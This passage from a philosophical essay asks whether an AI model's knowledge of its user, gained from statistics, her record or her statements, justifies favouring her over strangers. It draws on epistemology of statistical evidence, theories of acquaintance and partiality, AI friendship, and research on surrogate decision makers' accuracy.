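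Whether evidence from similar users passes the causal test depends on what makes them similar. What other people want is neither a cause nor an effect of what the woman wants, but a shared circumstance may cause both. Suppose the assistant compares her with other people on overnight flights, who want window seats because they can sleep against the wall. The overnight flight may cause her to want one too, much as the party caused the drivers to drive badly. Thomson allowed for this with the example of a rejected job applicant who presents figures showing that an employer's workforce differs greatly in racial composition from the local population. The figures are statistical, but they suggest an intention to discriminate, which would explain both the figures and his rejection. So group statistics are not always naked, but they are if the assistant groups the woman with people of her age and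 has no idea why age should matter.

On Thomson's view, individualised evidence is still not enough for knowledge. The reason for a belief must also guarantee its truth, so that being right is not just luck. In one of her examples, a woman knows that a friend will lose a lottery because the seller tore up the friend's stub and the organisers will draw the winner from the stubs. A record of nine window seats in ten flights hardly guarantees anything about the eleventh. The statement comes closer to a guarantee, and it resembles Thomson's example of cold chicken she put in the icebox that morning. Ordinarily she can say she knows it is still there, although burglars might have eaten it. But if someone stood to lose a great deal by relying on her word, she would have to get up and look.

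This last requirement concerns what a person may say more than what she knows. According to Thomson, anyone who says "I know" invites the listener to rely on them, and should say it only if they are fairly sure of having a guarantee. She also thought the loss from wrongly relying on a claim must be weighed against the loss from wrongly ignoring it. An assistant could therefore be honest about its grounds by telling the woman that people on overnight flights usually like window seats and asking whether she does. But Thomson was discussing losses to the listener. If the assistant is wrong about the last window seat, another passenger who wanted it may lose out too, without having heard anything the assistant said.

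### What would have happened if she had wanted the aisle

Enoch and colleagues reject the causal theory of knowledge behind Thomson's account, and say that almost everyone else now rejects it too. They rely instead on *sensitivity*. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. The newspaper reader's belief that she has lost is sensitive, because if she had won, the newspaper would probably have printed her numbers. Someone who reasons from the odds would believe that she had lost even if she had won. Likewise, a belief about which company's bus caused an accident is not sensitive if it is based only on each company's share of the traffic, because those shares would be the same whichever company's bus was involved.

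An assistant that relies on the preferences of similar users fails this test. If the woman had wanted an aisle seat, 90% of similar users would still have wanted window seats, and the assistant would still have booked her a window seat.

Her record and her statement would reflect some reasons for not wanting the window but not others. If she had never liked windows, she would have chosen other seats and would not have told the assistant that she liked them. But if she likes windows and hurt her knee on Tuesday, so that she needs the aisle this week, her record and last month's statement would be exactly the same, and the assistant would wrongly conclude that she wants the window. For someone who does like windows, a temporary reason like this is probably the most likely reason she would not want one. The assistant's belief that she generally likes windows is therefore sensitive, but its belief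 that she wants this window probably is not. Only newer evidence, such as her answer to a question today, would make the second belief sensitive too.

Enoch and colleagues hold that sensitivity makes a belief better, other things being equal, without insisting that knowledge requires it. This avoids many counterexamples. On this weaker view, her record and her statement are better evidence than data about similar users because they would reveal at least some of the ways the assistant could be wrong.

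A language model can have sensitive evidence and still reach a conclusion that isn't sensitive. The assistant may have the user's statement in memory but base the booking on something else. Some models kept classifying users by their hobbies after the users had said who they were, and an assistant could likewise book a window seat because of the woman's age when she had asked for an aisle seat. Developers can check for this, as they could not with a human witness, by changing only the stored statement to "aisle" and seeing whether the booking changes.

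The philosopher Duncan Pritchard prefers a related condition called *safety*. As *Lotteries, Possible Worlds, and Probability* (2022) explains it, a person knows something only if it could not easily have been false, where "easily" does not mean "with a high probability". The belief that a lottery ticket will lose is unsafe because, although the ticket has a tiny chance of winning, it would win if a few balls fell differently.

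If the woman has loved looking out of aeroplanes since childhood, she could not easily have failed to want a window seat, whereas a lottery draw could easily have gone differently. The assistant's belief that she wants one would then be safe even if it relied only on similar users. MacFarlane (2019), in *On Probabilistic Knowledge*, notes that true mathematical beliefs trivially satisfy the usual safety condition, since no nearby possibility makes them false, yet nobody would call a lucky guess at a sum knowledge. A stricter version of safety avoids this problem by also considering other beliefs the same method could produce. The same reasoning about similar users could easily have led to a false belief about the next customer, who happens to be one of the 10%. Whether a belief is safe then depends on how broadly the method is described, a difficulty that also arises for reliabilism.

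Critics doubt that safety adds anything to probability. *Lotteries, Possible Worlds, and Probability* argues that considering nearby possibilities has no epistemic advantage over considering how probable the evidence makes a belief. Pritchard extended his approach from luck to risk in *Risk* (2015), and Yang (2019) replied that defenders of the approach have given no reason to worry about this kind of risk. *An objection to the modal account of risk* (2023) raises the question of whether risk is objective or varies with perspective. The woman knows whether her knee hurts, so she may see no risk in a booking that is risky from the assistant's point of view.

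### Errors that need explaining

In Smith's example, Joe is one of a hundred people who carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and the till shows that only one of them paid. Smith thinks that someone with no other information may believe that Joe very likely stole his television, but not that he did steal it. Eyewitness testimony could justify the stronger belief, even if it made theft slightly less than 99% probable.

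He explains the difference using *normic support*. Evidence normically supports a conclusion if, given that evidence, the conclusion's being false would require more explanation than its being true. Enoch and colleagues illustrate this with the buses. If a witness identified a blue bus and the bus was red, something must have gone wrong with her eyesight, memory or honesty. If a court relied on a 70% market share and was wrong, the error needs no explanation, because the court knew it would be wrong about 30% of the time.

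The same contrast holds between the woman's own statement and data about similar users. If she said last month that she likes windows and now wants an aisle, there must be some explanation, perhaps a sore knee or a careless remark, whereas no explanation is needed if 90% of similar users want windows and she is among the other 10%. Normic support also differs from sensitivity here, because her statement can normically support the conclusion that she wants a window even if a sore knee would have gone unnoticed. Enoch and colleagues understand Smith to reject sensitivity for this sort of reason, that good evidence can mislead.

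Her record of nine window seats in ten flights is a borderline case. If she had sat by the window on all ten, a request for an aisle seat would be surprising. As it is, such a request might need no more explanation than the earlier exception did, unless that exception had an obvious cause, such as a flight with no window seats left. An assistant would need to know why she took the aisle seat that time, and the count doesn't include the reason. Enoch and colleagues complain that nobody has a clear account of what calls for explanation, and borderline cases like this one support their complaint.

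### Which method is reliable?

The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed a simpler standard, known as *reliabilism*, in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). It holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, even if the person can't explain why the process works. The standard suits assistants because developers can count how often an assistant is right without deciding whether it understands anything.

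Every inference belongs to many processes at once, and philosophers call the problem of choosing between them the *generality problem*. Suppose a developer finds that inferences from similar users are right 90% of the time about window seats, 75% about travel in general and 60% overall. The assistant's guess about the woman belongs to all three categories. The narrowest process, inferring what this woman wants on this flight, has happened only once, so it is either 100% or 0% reliable.

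A common reply in the human case is to classify the process as psychologists would, for example as reading a face or recalling a name. This helps less with a language model, which uses the same network for every answer, whether it is guessing which seat a user prefers or adding up a bill. Researchers might find more specific mechanisms inside the network, but until they do, the choice of category will depend on what developers decided to log.

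Statisticians have a similar difficulty, the *reference-class problem*. The woman may belong to one group in which 90% want window seats and another, such as passengers with tight connections, in which only 40% do. Enoch and colleagues set this problem aside because it arguably affects witnesses as well. A witness who is right about 70% of buses may be right about fewer of them at night. That is fair, but the original 90% still depended on someone's choice of which other people to compare her with.

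Even once the process is specified, reliability alone doesn't solve the lottery puzzle. Concluding from the odds that a ticket has lost is extremely reliable, yet the ticket holder does not seem to know it has lost. In earlier work on perception, Goldman required a knower to be able to distinguish the truth from relevant alternatives, and Enoch and colleagues count him among the leading proponents of views like sensitivity. Data about similar users does not help an assistant distinguish a woman who wants a window seat from one who wants an aisle seat.

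| Account | Similar users | Her record | Her statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal link (Thomson) | Fails, unless what makes them similar also causes the want | Has the link if she chose the seats, but offers no guarantee | Has the link, and comes close to a guarantee |
| Sensitivity | Fails | Would reveal a lasting dislike, but not a sore knee | Would reveal a lasting dislike, but not a sore knee |
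| Safety | Passes only if her taste is stable and the method is ignored | Doubtful, since she sometimes wants an aisle | Passes if her taste is stable |
| Normic support (Smith) | Fails | Unclear | Passes |
| Reliabilism | Depends on the process chosen | Depends on the process chosen | Depends on the process chosen |

The accounts disagree most about her record because it combines two kinds of evidence. It looks individualised because it is about her rather than other people. But it is also statistical, because this flight is one of her flights, just as the bus in the accident was one of the buses in town. An assistant can learn from her record what she is like and still be relying on a frequency when it concludes what she wants today.

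### Knowing that she probably wants it

An assistant might need to know only that the woman *probably* wants the window. Moss argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* that degrees of belief can themselves be knowledge. On her view, believing that snow is likely means having a high degree of belief that it will snow, not having a belief about how often it snows at this time of year. So knowing that 90% of similar users want windows is different from knowing that this woman is 90% likely to want one.

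MacFarlane explains Moss's view of naked statistics using the case of a rodeo whose organisers know that 60% of the audience climbed the fence to avoid paying. They consider suing one spectator, Elwood. Their credence of 0.6 that he climbed the fence is justified, but according to Moss they do not know that he is 60% likely to have climbed it, because they cannot rule out that he is an exception to the statistic.

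Moss connects this with a moral *rule of consideration*. In many situations, people forming an opinion about someone ought to keep in mind that the person may be an exception to a generalisation. An assistant that followed the rule would have to take seriously the possibility that the woman is unlike other users. Without further evidence, it would not even know that she probably wants the window. Her statement doesn't raise this difficulty, since it is not a generalisation about other people.

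The rule affects whether a credence counts as knowledge, and it does not require the assistant to lower that credence. The 90% figure already allows for exceptions, so lowering it would make the assistant less well calibrated, as would lowering it for moral reasons. The assistant can follow the rule by keeping its credence at 90% and asking the woman what she wants. The rule gives less guidance when there is no time to ask.

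Probabilistic knowledge must also be true, and Moss holds that a claim of probability is false if the event certainly didn't happen. Someone may be justified in thinking that James Bond is probably in London, but on this view the thought is false if he is not there. Suppose that 100 users have each said that they like windows, and 90 of them want one today. The assistant has the same evidence and the same 90% confidence about each user. On Moss's view, it can know that the user probably wants a window in at most 90 cases, because the claim is false in the other ten.

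MacFarlane finds a similar tension over time. Someone who has not yet looked at a fair coin seems to know that it is 50% likely to have landed heads. Once she looks, she will know how it landed, so she will judge that the earlier claim was false and that she never knew it. An assistant that learns that the woman wants the aisle would similarly have to deny that it ever knew she probably wanted the window, however sensible its estimate was. MacFarlane suggests that the truth of such claims depends on the information of whoever assesses them, a view Moss declines to adopt. Whichever of them is right, the assistant cannot tell in advance which of its 90% estimates count as knowledge, so it can't use the distinction to decide which seats to book.

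### Does acting on an inference require knowledge?

John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley defend a *knowledge norm of action* in *Knowledge and Action* (2008). Roughly, when a choice depends on whether something is true, a person may treat it as a reason for acting only if she knows it. Lottery cases make the norm attractive. It would be foolish to sell a ticket for a penny before the draw on the grounds that it will lose, even though it almost certainly will. The norm explains the mistake, because the seller does not know that the ticket will lose and so should not treat that as a reason to sell.

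On this view, an assistant must not reason "she wants the window, so I should book it" from data about similar users alone. If it knows that 90% of similar users want windows, it can still act on that frequency, as a gambler acts on known odds. If Moss is right, it could also act on probabilities that are themselves knowledge. The norm therefore allows action under uncertainty but forbids treating a guess as settled, which would mean ignoring the 10% chance of being wrong when something important depends on it.

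People who think that calibrated credence is enough can explain the same cases without mentioning knowledge. Selling the ticket for a penny is foolish because even a small chance of a large prize is worth more than a penny. Booking a window seat is reasonable if its expected benefit outweighs any burden on other people, as in the earlier formula for favouring. Enoch and colleagues agree that statistics can justify actions, such as avoiding sandwiches from a deli with a questionable record. A person can reasonably do this without knowing that today's sandwich is bad.

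Enoch and colleagues also describe a choice between two criminal justice systems for one's children. One convicts only on evidence that meets the best standards of knowledge. The other does less well by those standards but convicts fewer innocent people. They choose the second, more accurate system and regard preferring the first as a kind of fetishism. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, a later paper by members of the same team, returns to the charge of fetishism. *Three conceptions of risk* similarly argues that safety and normic support are unacceptable as measures of risk in any theory of how to make decisions.

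A comparison of two assistants makes the cost clear. Suppose one acts only on users' past statements and is right 85% of the time, while another acts only on statistics about similar users and is right 99% of the time. Smith's standard could favour the first, because its errors would call for explanation. Out of 100 bookings, it would get 15 wrong and the other assistant would get one wrong. If the errors were equally harmful, it is hard to see why either the users or the passengers who lost seats to them should prefer the first. (The accuracy figures for real models suggest that 99% is a fantasy, but the argument needs only a gap.)

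Some legal scholars argue that naked statistics can be enough for a conviction or a finding of liability, as Krauss does in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence* (2022). Courts already accept something close to this in cases about toxic substances, as Vishnu Sridharan describes in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2025). The Texas Supreme Court considered a disease that affects six in 1,000 people who do not take a certain drug. If more than 12 in 1,000 people who take it get the disease, the drug may more likely than not have caused any given case among them. With 15 cases in 1,000, about nine, or 60%, would be due to the drug, but the figures don't show which nine. Sridharan argues that the causal, sensitivity and normic accounts all fail to explain why courts treat these cases differently from the bus case.

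One difference may be that better evidence is often unavailable in the toxic cases. Such diseases can take 20 or 30 years to appear, and a court that refused to use statistics would leave many victims with no remedy. An assistant can usually ask the woman about the seat and get better evidence than any of the three kinds it started with. The toxic cases therefore support relying on statistics when asking is impossible, for example if the last seat will be gone before she wakes. They give much less support to an assistant that prefers not to interrupt her.

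Enoch and colleagues think courts should distinguish statistical evidence from other kinds, because the law gives people an incentive to obey it only if verdicts depend on what they do. Suppose that a thousand people attend an event at a stadium and only ten bought tickets. If a court would convict any of them on those figures alone, it would convict someone who had paid as readily as someone who had not, so the threat of conviction gives nobody a reason to pay.

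Users have a comparable interest in assistants that respond to what they do. If an assistant books seats using only data about similar users, a woman who always chooses the aisle and has said so gets the same seat as someone who has never mentioned it, so she has little reason to tell the assistant anything. If it gives what she says more weight than data about others, she has a reason to tell it what she wants, and its information about her improves.

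Evidence about the woman in particular would matter even if statistics alone could give the assistant knowledge of what she wants. When the stakes are equal, the epistemic defence favours her only if the assistant is surer of what she wants than of what the passenger who would lose the seat wants. If both belong to a group in which 90% want window seats, that statistic cannot make the assistant surer about her, but her statement that she likes window seats can.

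Naked statistics can distinguish between two people only if they belong to different groups. If 90% of a woman's group want window seats and 50% of a man's group do, calibrated credences favour her, even though the assistant has learned nothing about either of them as an individual. Someone who thinks only credence matters must accept this result when the figures are sound and the assistant can't ask either person. The rule of consideration would still require the assistant to remember that she may be one of the 10% who don't want a window seat, and that he may want it as much as anyone.

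## Does favouring someone require being acquainted with them?

Suppose that an assistant's inference met every standard of knowledge, so that it knew the woman wanted the window seat. Someone could still complain that it doesn't know *her*. In the interview *Encountering One Another*, the philosopher Eleonore Stump says that if her son rang to say he had met someone, he could describe her for hours and Stump would still want to see her, because knowing a person is different from knowing things about her. Many people would add that a friend may take someone's side because she knows the person, and that a stranger lacks this reason however many facts he has collected.

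### Knowing a person and knowing about them

Philosophers often use "acquaintance" in a technical sense that doesn't help here. Bertrand Russell's *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description* (1912) defines it as direct awareness of something, without inference or knowledge of truths. Someone looking at a table is acquainted with the colour and smoothness she sees and feels, but she knows the table itself only as whatever causes those sensations. Russell thought people are also acquainted with their own thoughts and feelings, but never with another person's mind. Even a friend of the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck was acquainted only with sensations that the friend connected with Bismarck's body. By this standard a mother is not acquainted with her own son, so a lack of acquaintance can't be what separates an assistant from a friend.

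The mother does know her son in the ordinary sense. Many languages have a separate verb for this sense, such as *conocer* in Spanish and *kennen* in German. In *Epistemology Personalized*, the philosopher Matthew Benton argues that English speakers also distinguish knowing a person from knowing a fact, though they use one verb for both. They wouldn't shorten "Hannah knows that penguins waddle, and Ted knows John" by leaving out the second "knows".

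Benton describes three degrees of involvement with a person, from least to most: learning facts about them second-hand, for example from a newspaper; observing them directly; and interacting with them so that each treats the other as a "you". In his example, Juan and Julia have sat on the same large committees for years. They know each other's names and jobs and have heard each other speak, but they have never addressed each other, so they do not know each other personally. Nor does a stalker know his target personally, and a biographer might know more facts about her subject than he does and still not know him personally.

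On Benton's account, two people can know each other only if each has offered the other some of their own thoughts, words, attitudes or emotions and paid attention to what the other offered. They can do this through a machine, so pen pals who have never met may know each other. He also thinks that one person knows another only if the other knows them too.

Stump requires less. In *Modes of Knowing* (2020), she sets out conditions for experiencing someone as a "you". The observer must be aware of the other as a person without depending on a third person's report, and the other person must be conscious but need not know they are being observed. Polonius experiences Hamlet in this way while hiding behind a screen to watch him talk to his mother.

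Talbert, whose work Benton discusses, thinks that knowing someone well involves a skill at dealing with that particular person, which develops as the two share experiences. She also thinks that "the other must consent to be known", a condition that a biographer does not have to meet.

None of these philosophers lists openness to correction as a condition, but two-way dealings make correction possible. If a biographer concludes from a dead man's letters that he hated parties, when he only hated the one he was writing about, he can't correct her. A friend who made the same mistake while he was alive would probably be corrected the next time she declined an invitation on his behalf.

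### Why acquaintance might matter to partiality

Sidgwick valued affection partly because it leads people to study what would make their friends happy. This suggests an *accuracy reading*, on which acquaintance matters because it is how we usually come to have accurate beliefs about people. On this reading, if a statistical method produced equally accurate and well-calibrated beliefs, they would justify just as much favouring. On a *relationship reading*, acquaintance is part of the relationship that justifies favouring someone, so no amount of accuracy can replace it.

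The accuracy and relationship readings give different answers when a person knows a stranger's tastes better than a friend's. Suppose the biographer's subject is alive, though she has never met him, and she has a spare concert ticket. After four years of research, she is sure he would love the concert, but much less sure her oldest friend would. On the accuracy reading, she has more reason to send the ticket to her subject. Most people would probably say she may still give it to her friend, which supports the relationship reading, at least for human friendships.

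Pruss (2026), in *Second person knowledge and reciprocal interaction*, uses a thought experiment to ask whether interacting with a person adds anything to one's knowledge of them. Alice and Bob have never met. Without realising it, they end up on separate planets that had been identical until then, and each gets to know a robot that looks like the other and behaves at random. By chance, the robot Bob does exactly what the real Bob is doing on the other planet, and the robot Alice likewise matches the real Alice. Then someone tells them everything. Pruss thinks a case can be made that Alice now knows about as much about Bob as she would have learned from a normal relationship with him, although the two have never interacted. He allows that interaction might add something else that he can't identify.

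A commenter on Pruss's post proposes that knowing Steve may be like knowing oak trees. It would mean being able to guess well about new questions, such as whether Steve would like a particular birthday present, and someone might gain this ability by hearing enough stories about him. Pruss is sympathetic but points out that defenders of interpersonal knowledge would disagree. If the commenter is right, researchers can test a model for acquaintance by asking it new questions about a person, as Peng and colleagues did with their digital twins. The twins did badly, though success was possible.

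The philosopher Katalin Farkas (2023) doubts that knowing someone in this sense is a kind of knowledge. She thinks it should be studied with "social, personal and emotional relationships" (quoted in Benton, *The Epistemology of Interpersonal Relations*). Her view would leave the relationship reading intact, since a tie between two people can matter morally whether or not it counts as knowledge.

But the epistemic defence gives personal ties no weight of their own, so the relationship reading cannot be part of it. A sceptic who objects that an assistant has accurate beliefs about its user but no acquaintance with her is objecting to some other defence of partiality. Within the epistemic defence, a lack of acquaintance matters only if it makes the assistant less accurate or more likely to misjudge its own accuracy.

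### Are friends and partners more accurate than software?

Software could rival friends at judging personality years before today's chatbots existed. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, studied 86,220 volunteers who had rated their own personalities on a 100-item questionnaire. A program predicted these ratings from the pages and posts each volunteer had "liked" on Facebook, and some of the volunteers' Facebook friends filled in a short questionnaire about them. The program's predictions correlated at 0.56 with the volunteers' own ratings, compared with 0.49 for the friends' judgements. If the scores follow a bell curve, the program would rank two volunteers on a trait in the same order as their own ratings about 69% of the time, and a friend would about 66% of the time.

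The program needed only 10 Likes to judge someone's personality better than a work colleague could, 70 to beat a friend or roommate, 150 to beat a family member and 300 to beat a spouse, according to Stanford University's *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality than friends* (2015). The average user had about 227, so a spouse was still slightly better than the program for a typical volunteer.

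These results support the accuracy reading, because the program never dealt with anyone and still did as well as people who had. They also show that friends order two people correctly only two times in three, which is well short of the knowledge the epistemic defence implies they have.

The comparison was not entirely fair to the friends, who answered only ten questions about each volunteer. It also treated the volunteers' self-ratings as the truth, and people can be wrong about how agreeable they are. Youyou and colleagues partly addressed this worry by showing that the program's judgements predicted outcomes such as drug use, political attitudes and physical health better than the human ones did. For some outcomes, they were also more accurate than the volunteers' own ratings.

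A larger problem is that knowing people's traits is a poor substitute for knowing what they want. Suppose a program correctly identifies the woman with the rash as anxious. Anxious people may mind waiting more than others on average, but her husband knows that she is flying to a wedding on Friday and has been dreading the photographs. The study's scoring did not count this kind of knowledge, although it bears much more directly than her anxiety on whether she needs Thursday's appointment. According to Stanford University, the researchers thought people might remain better at judging traits that leave no digital footprint or depend on subtle cognition.

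Language models can now judge traits from what people say about their lives. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring* tested seven commercial models, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude, on people's spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. Agreement between the models' scores and people's self-ratings was similar to or higher than several established benchmarks, including the agreement between people's self-ratings and others' ratings of them. But the University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell what kind of person you are* acknowledged that the study did not directly compare the models with the participants' friends or families.

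The models did much better here than Peng and colleagues' digital twins, probably because a diary reveals a lot about how anxious or outgoing its writer is. The ideal test for favouring would have an assistant and a close friend predict the same user choices in advance and say how sure they were.

### What dealing with someone adds to accuracy

A friend learns a lot without being deliberately told. Over lunch, for example, she would notice the sore knee that makes the woman want an aisle seat this week. Stump retells the neurologist Oliver Sacks's story of hospital patients who had lost the ability to understand speech but burst out laughing at a politician on television because they could tell he was lying. Assistants that process voice or video may pick up some such cues, but a text assistant depends on what its user types.

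Dealing with someone can also change what there is to know about them. Benton argues that when two people get to know each other, each lets the other influence how they understand themselves, so their exchanges partly shape who they are. This happens in a small way with appointments. Until someone asks her, the woman may have no view about waiting three weeks, and she may realise as she answers that she doesn't mind. Before then, she has very little preference for a prediction to match. Even on the accuracy reading, no statistical method can fully replace the conversation in such a case.

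An assistant can have that conversation as easily as a friend can, but it can also spoil it with a leading question. If it asks, "You'd hate to wait three weeks, wouldn't you?", she may agree with a feeling she did not have a moment earlier. The man on the waiting list would then lose the opening because of a preference the assistant had helped to create. It is safer to ask her plainly whether either date would suit her.

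Benton describes another effect of acquaintance that would make an assistant worse. Jill and Sam have the same evidence that Tom will do something he has committed to. The time arrives and Tom hasn't done it. Jill knows Tom personally, and Benton thinks this can justify her in continuing to believe for a while that he will. Such loyalty may be admirable in a friend, but an assistant that became surer of what its user wants just because they had talked a lot, without learning anything relevant, would be overconfident.

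### What a relationship could justify

The relationship reading should be considered separately, because most people's reasons for favouring their friends have little to do with prediction. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man can save only one of two drowning people, and one of them is his wife. If he stops to consider whether saving her would promote general happiness, something is wrong with his marriage. Presumably the same would be true if he stopped to consider which of the two he understood more accurately.

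In *Solving the Puzzle of Partiality*, Um asks how favouring someone can be justified if everyone is equally valuable. On Simon Keller's *individuals view*, a person's reason for helping her friend is that it would be good for him and that he matters. Their friendship is not itself the reason and only allows his good to be a special reason for her, much as the absence of coercion allows a promise to be binding without being the reason for keeping it.

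To support this view, Keller imagines a man on a pier with a life preserver who cannot see the water. Someone above him tells him that a person is drowning, then that it is a good friend of his, and finally that it is Donald. Keller thinks the man's motive is complete only when he learns that it is Donald. Um replies that the man had enough reason to throw the life preserver as soon as he heard that someone was drowning. Donald's value cannot explain why the man would save him before someone else, because the other person would be just as valuable. To explain that, the man has to mention that Donald is his friend.

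Williams offered a different justification, the *projects view*, on which people may favour those close to them because their commitments to particular people help make them who they are. Um objects that this gets the motive wrong, since someone who helps a friend is usually thinking about the friend, not her own projects. Investing in a project also creates no duty to continue it, whereas a son owes his ageing parents care however little he has invested in them.

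Niko Kolodny and others defend the *relationships view*, on which a friendship is valuable for its own sake and gives each friend reasons to favour the other. Um finds it odd to locate this value in the relationship itself. On his alternative, the *relational activity view*, the value lies in how intimates care about each other and in the special values that arise between them as they do so.

None of these views justifies an assistant in favouring someone merely because it predicts her preferences well. On Keller's view, the woman matters no more than the man on the waiting list, and her good could give the assistant a special reason to act only if the assistant had a special relationship with her. It is hard to believe that a developer could entitle a user to the man's appointment by training an assistant to be utterly devoted to her, though such training might make the projects view seem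 easier to satisfy. Kolodny's view requires a relationship with value of its own, and Um's requires one in which each party cares about the other.

If an assistant did have such a relationship with its user, it could favour her far more than the epistemic defence allows. Lange points out that a person may have to help her sister before a stranger even when the stranger's need is more urgent. In his example of giving two units of happiness to an old friend instead of five to a stranger, the friend's interests count at least two and a half times as much as the stranger's. In the clinic case, an assistant that counts both people equally has to be more than 75% confident that the woman minds waiting before taking the opening. If her interests counted two and a half times as much, it could take the opening at any confidence above 15%, even if it thought she very probably didn't mind.

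On the relationship reading, then, the quality of the assistant's inferences would hardly matter, and the man would lose out. Lange discusses a *distributive objection* to special duties that critics make on behalf of people in the man's position. Lange imagines three people who owe one another the same duties until two of them form a close relationship. The third gains nothing, but now has to compete with the priority the other two give each other. People tolerate this among friends, perhaps because most of them have friends too. They would have less reason to tolerate it if a user could gain priority over strangers by paying for an assistant with a longer memory.

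### Can an assistant be a friend?

Lott and Hasselberger (2025) argue in *With Friends Like These* that nobody can be friends with today's AI systems in the central sense of the word. Friends care about each other for the other's own sake, both know and welcome this, and they share some of their lives. A vet who treats animals very well but only for the money does not care about them for their own sake, because he would harm them if that paid better.

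Most people who doubt that a chatbot can be a friend say that it doesn't care about its user. Lott and Hasselberger agree, but they argue mainly that a user cannot sensibly care about a chatbot for its own sake, because it has no good of its own. Sand in the fuel line is bad for a car only because of what people want cars to do, whereas cyanide is bad for a camel whatever anyone wants from it. Lott and Hasselberger think chatbots are like cars in this respect.

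Lott and Hasselberger consider the objection that collectors love their cars, and reply that a collector values a car's beauty or history, which is different from caring about the car for its own sake. But chatbots, unlike cars, talk as if they had hopes and troubles. To address this, Lott and Hasselberger imagine Lamentbot, a program that plays a miserable person so that therapists can practise on it. Lamentbot works well when its character is doing badly. A virus that made it say "fourteen" over and over would be bad for the program, but only because its users need it to lament.

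Other writers accept one-sided relationships. Kate Darling compares robots to pets, which people can love without being loved equally in return. Nancy Jecker proposes "e-friendship" based on one-way affection, and Helen Ryland thinks that friendship comes in degrees, so some goodwill between a person and a robot may be enough for a slight degree of friendship. Lott and Hasselberger answer that it makes sense to care about a dog for its own sake because a dog has a good of its own. They also deny that Ryland has shown any goodwill on the robot's side, since building a machine not to harm people doesn't make it care about them.

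Lott and Hasselberger's claim about chatbots is open to dispute, because something made for a purpose can still have a good of its own. A sheepdog does, even though people bred its ancestors to herd sheep. Lott and Hasselberger could reply that a dog also maintains itself and has needs apart from herding, and that current chatbots have nothing comparable. That reply might not apply to later chatbots.

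Even if Lott and Hasselberger are right, their argument is less damaging to partiality than to friendship. A newborn baby cannot care about her father for his own sake, yet nobody thinks he should wait until she can before putting her first. So the user's inability to be a friend to the assistant doesn't show that the assistant may not favour her. Whether the assistant cares about her is more relevant, and an argument against favouring her would have to rest mostly on Lott and Hasselberger's answer to that question, which they regard as obvious.

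The mercenary vet would be acceptable under the epistemic defence. If he understands his patients better than anyone else does, they are lucky to have him, whatever his motives. But he has no personal bond with them that would justify putting them ahead of sicker animals elsewhere. Any duty he has to them comes from his job, as it does for Goodin's hospital doctors.

### Does a long memory amount to acquaintance?

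Suppose the woman has talked to the same assistant nearly every day for eight months. It remembers the rash, her sister's wedding and how much she dislikes phone calls. This meets several conditions for acquaintance, since she is conscious, no third person relays her words, and each side responds to the other. Neither Benton nor Stump objects to contact through a computer.

The remaining conditions concern the assistant's mind. Stump requires awareness of the other as a person, and Benton requires each side to offer thoughts, words, attitudes or emotions of its own. If addressing the woman as "you" and responding aptly to what she says is enough to meet these conditions, the assistant is better acquainted with her than Juan is with Julia. If they require a conscious mind and the assistant has none, it will learn more facts about her in another eight months of conversation but be no closer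 to knowing her.

Acquaintance also depends on how the user treats the assistant. Someone who types "dermatologist Thursday" is treating it like a search box, while someone who confides in it and argues with it is at least treating it as a "you". An assistant could therefore come closer to acquaintance with some users than with others who have used it for just as long.

It is also unclear what would be acquainted with her. If the developer replaces the underlying model but keeps the stored memories, the new model is like a doctor who has inherited a patient's file. It has the facts, but it took no part in the conversations they came from. Benton thinks that if one of two people completely forgets the other, neither knows the other any longer, even though the one who remembers keeps all the facts. On that view, deleting an assistant's memory would end any acquaintance at once, and it is doubtful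 that restoring the notes for a new model would bring it back. Replacing the model matters much less for accuracy, provided the notes are good and the new model uses them well.

Even an assistant with a perfect memory sees an unrepresentative sample of its user's life. People mostly turn to an assistant when they want something done, so it may often see a user when she is worried or in a hurry and almost never when she is relaxed. It might then conclude that she hates waiting, while a friend who had watched her casually put off three dentist's appointments would be slower to do so. An assistant could allow for this by treating urgency in her messages as weaker evidence of impatience than it seems.

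Some people who use AI companions do not feel that they know them. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) asked nine people about a companion called Lita, and six chose "someone I don't really know yet" to describe the relationship. Asked for a single word, one gave the Japanese for a passer-by, another the Japanese for a drifting ghost, and two said "a pet". They agreed with Lita's statements about its own tastes 72% of the time, but with its statements about relationships only 22% of the time. The sample was very small, several of the questionnaire's scales were unreliable, and someone who doesn't "really" know a companion yet may know it slightly. The answers also concern how well the users knew Lita, so they bear on whether Lita knew the users only if Benton is right that acquaintance is mutual. If he is, a companion cannot know a user who does not know it, however much it has stored about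 her.

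## What has the debate over predicting incapacitated patients' wishes shown?

Whenever a patient can no longer make decisions, hospitals rely on people who know the patient. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) describe a 26-year-old woman, S, whose heart stopped. Six months later, she is in a vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

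When a patient is incapacitated, doctors usually turn to a *surrogate*, either someone the patient named in advance or a close relative. Under the standard of *substituted judgment*, the surrogate must choose what the patient would have chosen, even if the surrogate would prefer something else. The epistemic defence of partiality assumes that relatives are good at judging this, and researchers have measured how often they are right.

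### How well relatives predict

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) is the source of the figure most writers cite, that surrogates correctly predict patients' wishes 68% of the time. This systematic review covered 16 studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers. Because an unconscious patient can't confirm a prediction, the studies asked people who could still make decisions what they would want in imagined situations, and separately asked their surrogates to predict the answers. One scenario described a patient who had been in a coma for months after a stroke and couldn't breathe without a machine, and asked whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stopped. Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than next of kin, nor were surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes more accurate than those who hadn't.

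Individual studies of whether discussion makes surrogates more accurate have had more mixed results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of similar studies, reports a median agreement between surrogates and patients of 71%, ranging from 33% to 100%. In one of its studies, from 1994, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. In another, from 1997, surrogates did better if they had listened to the patient talk about her values with a researcher.

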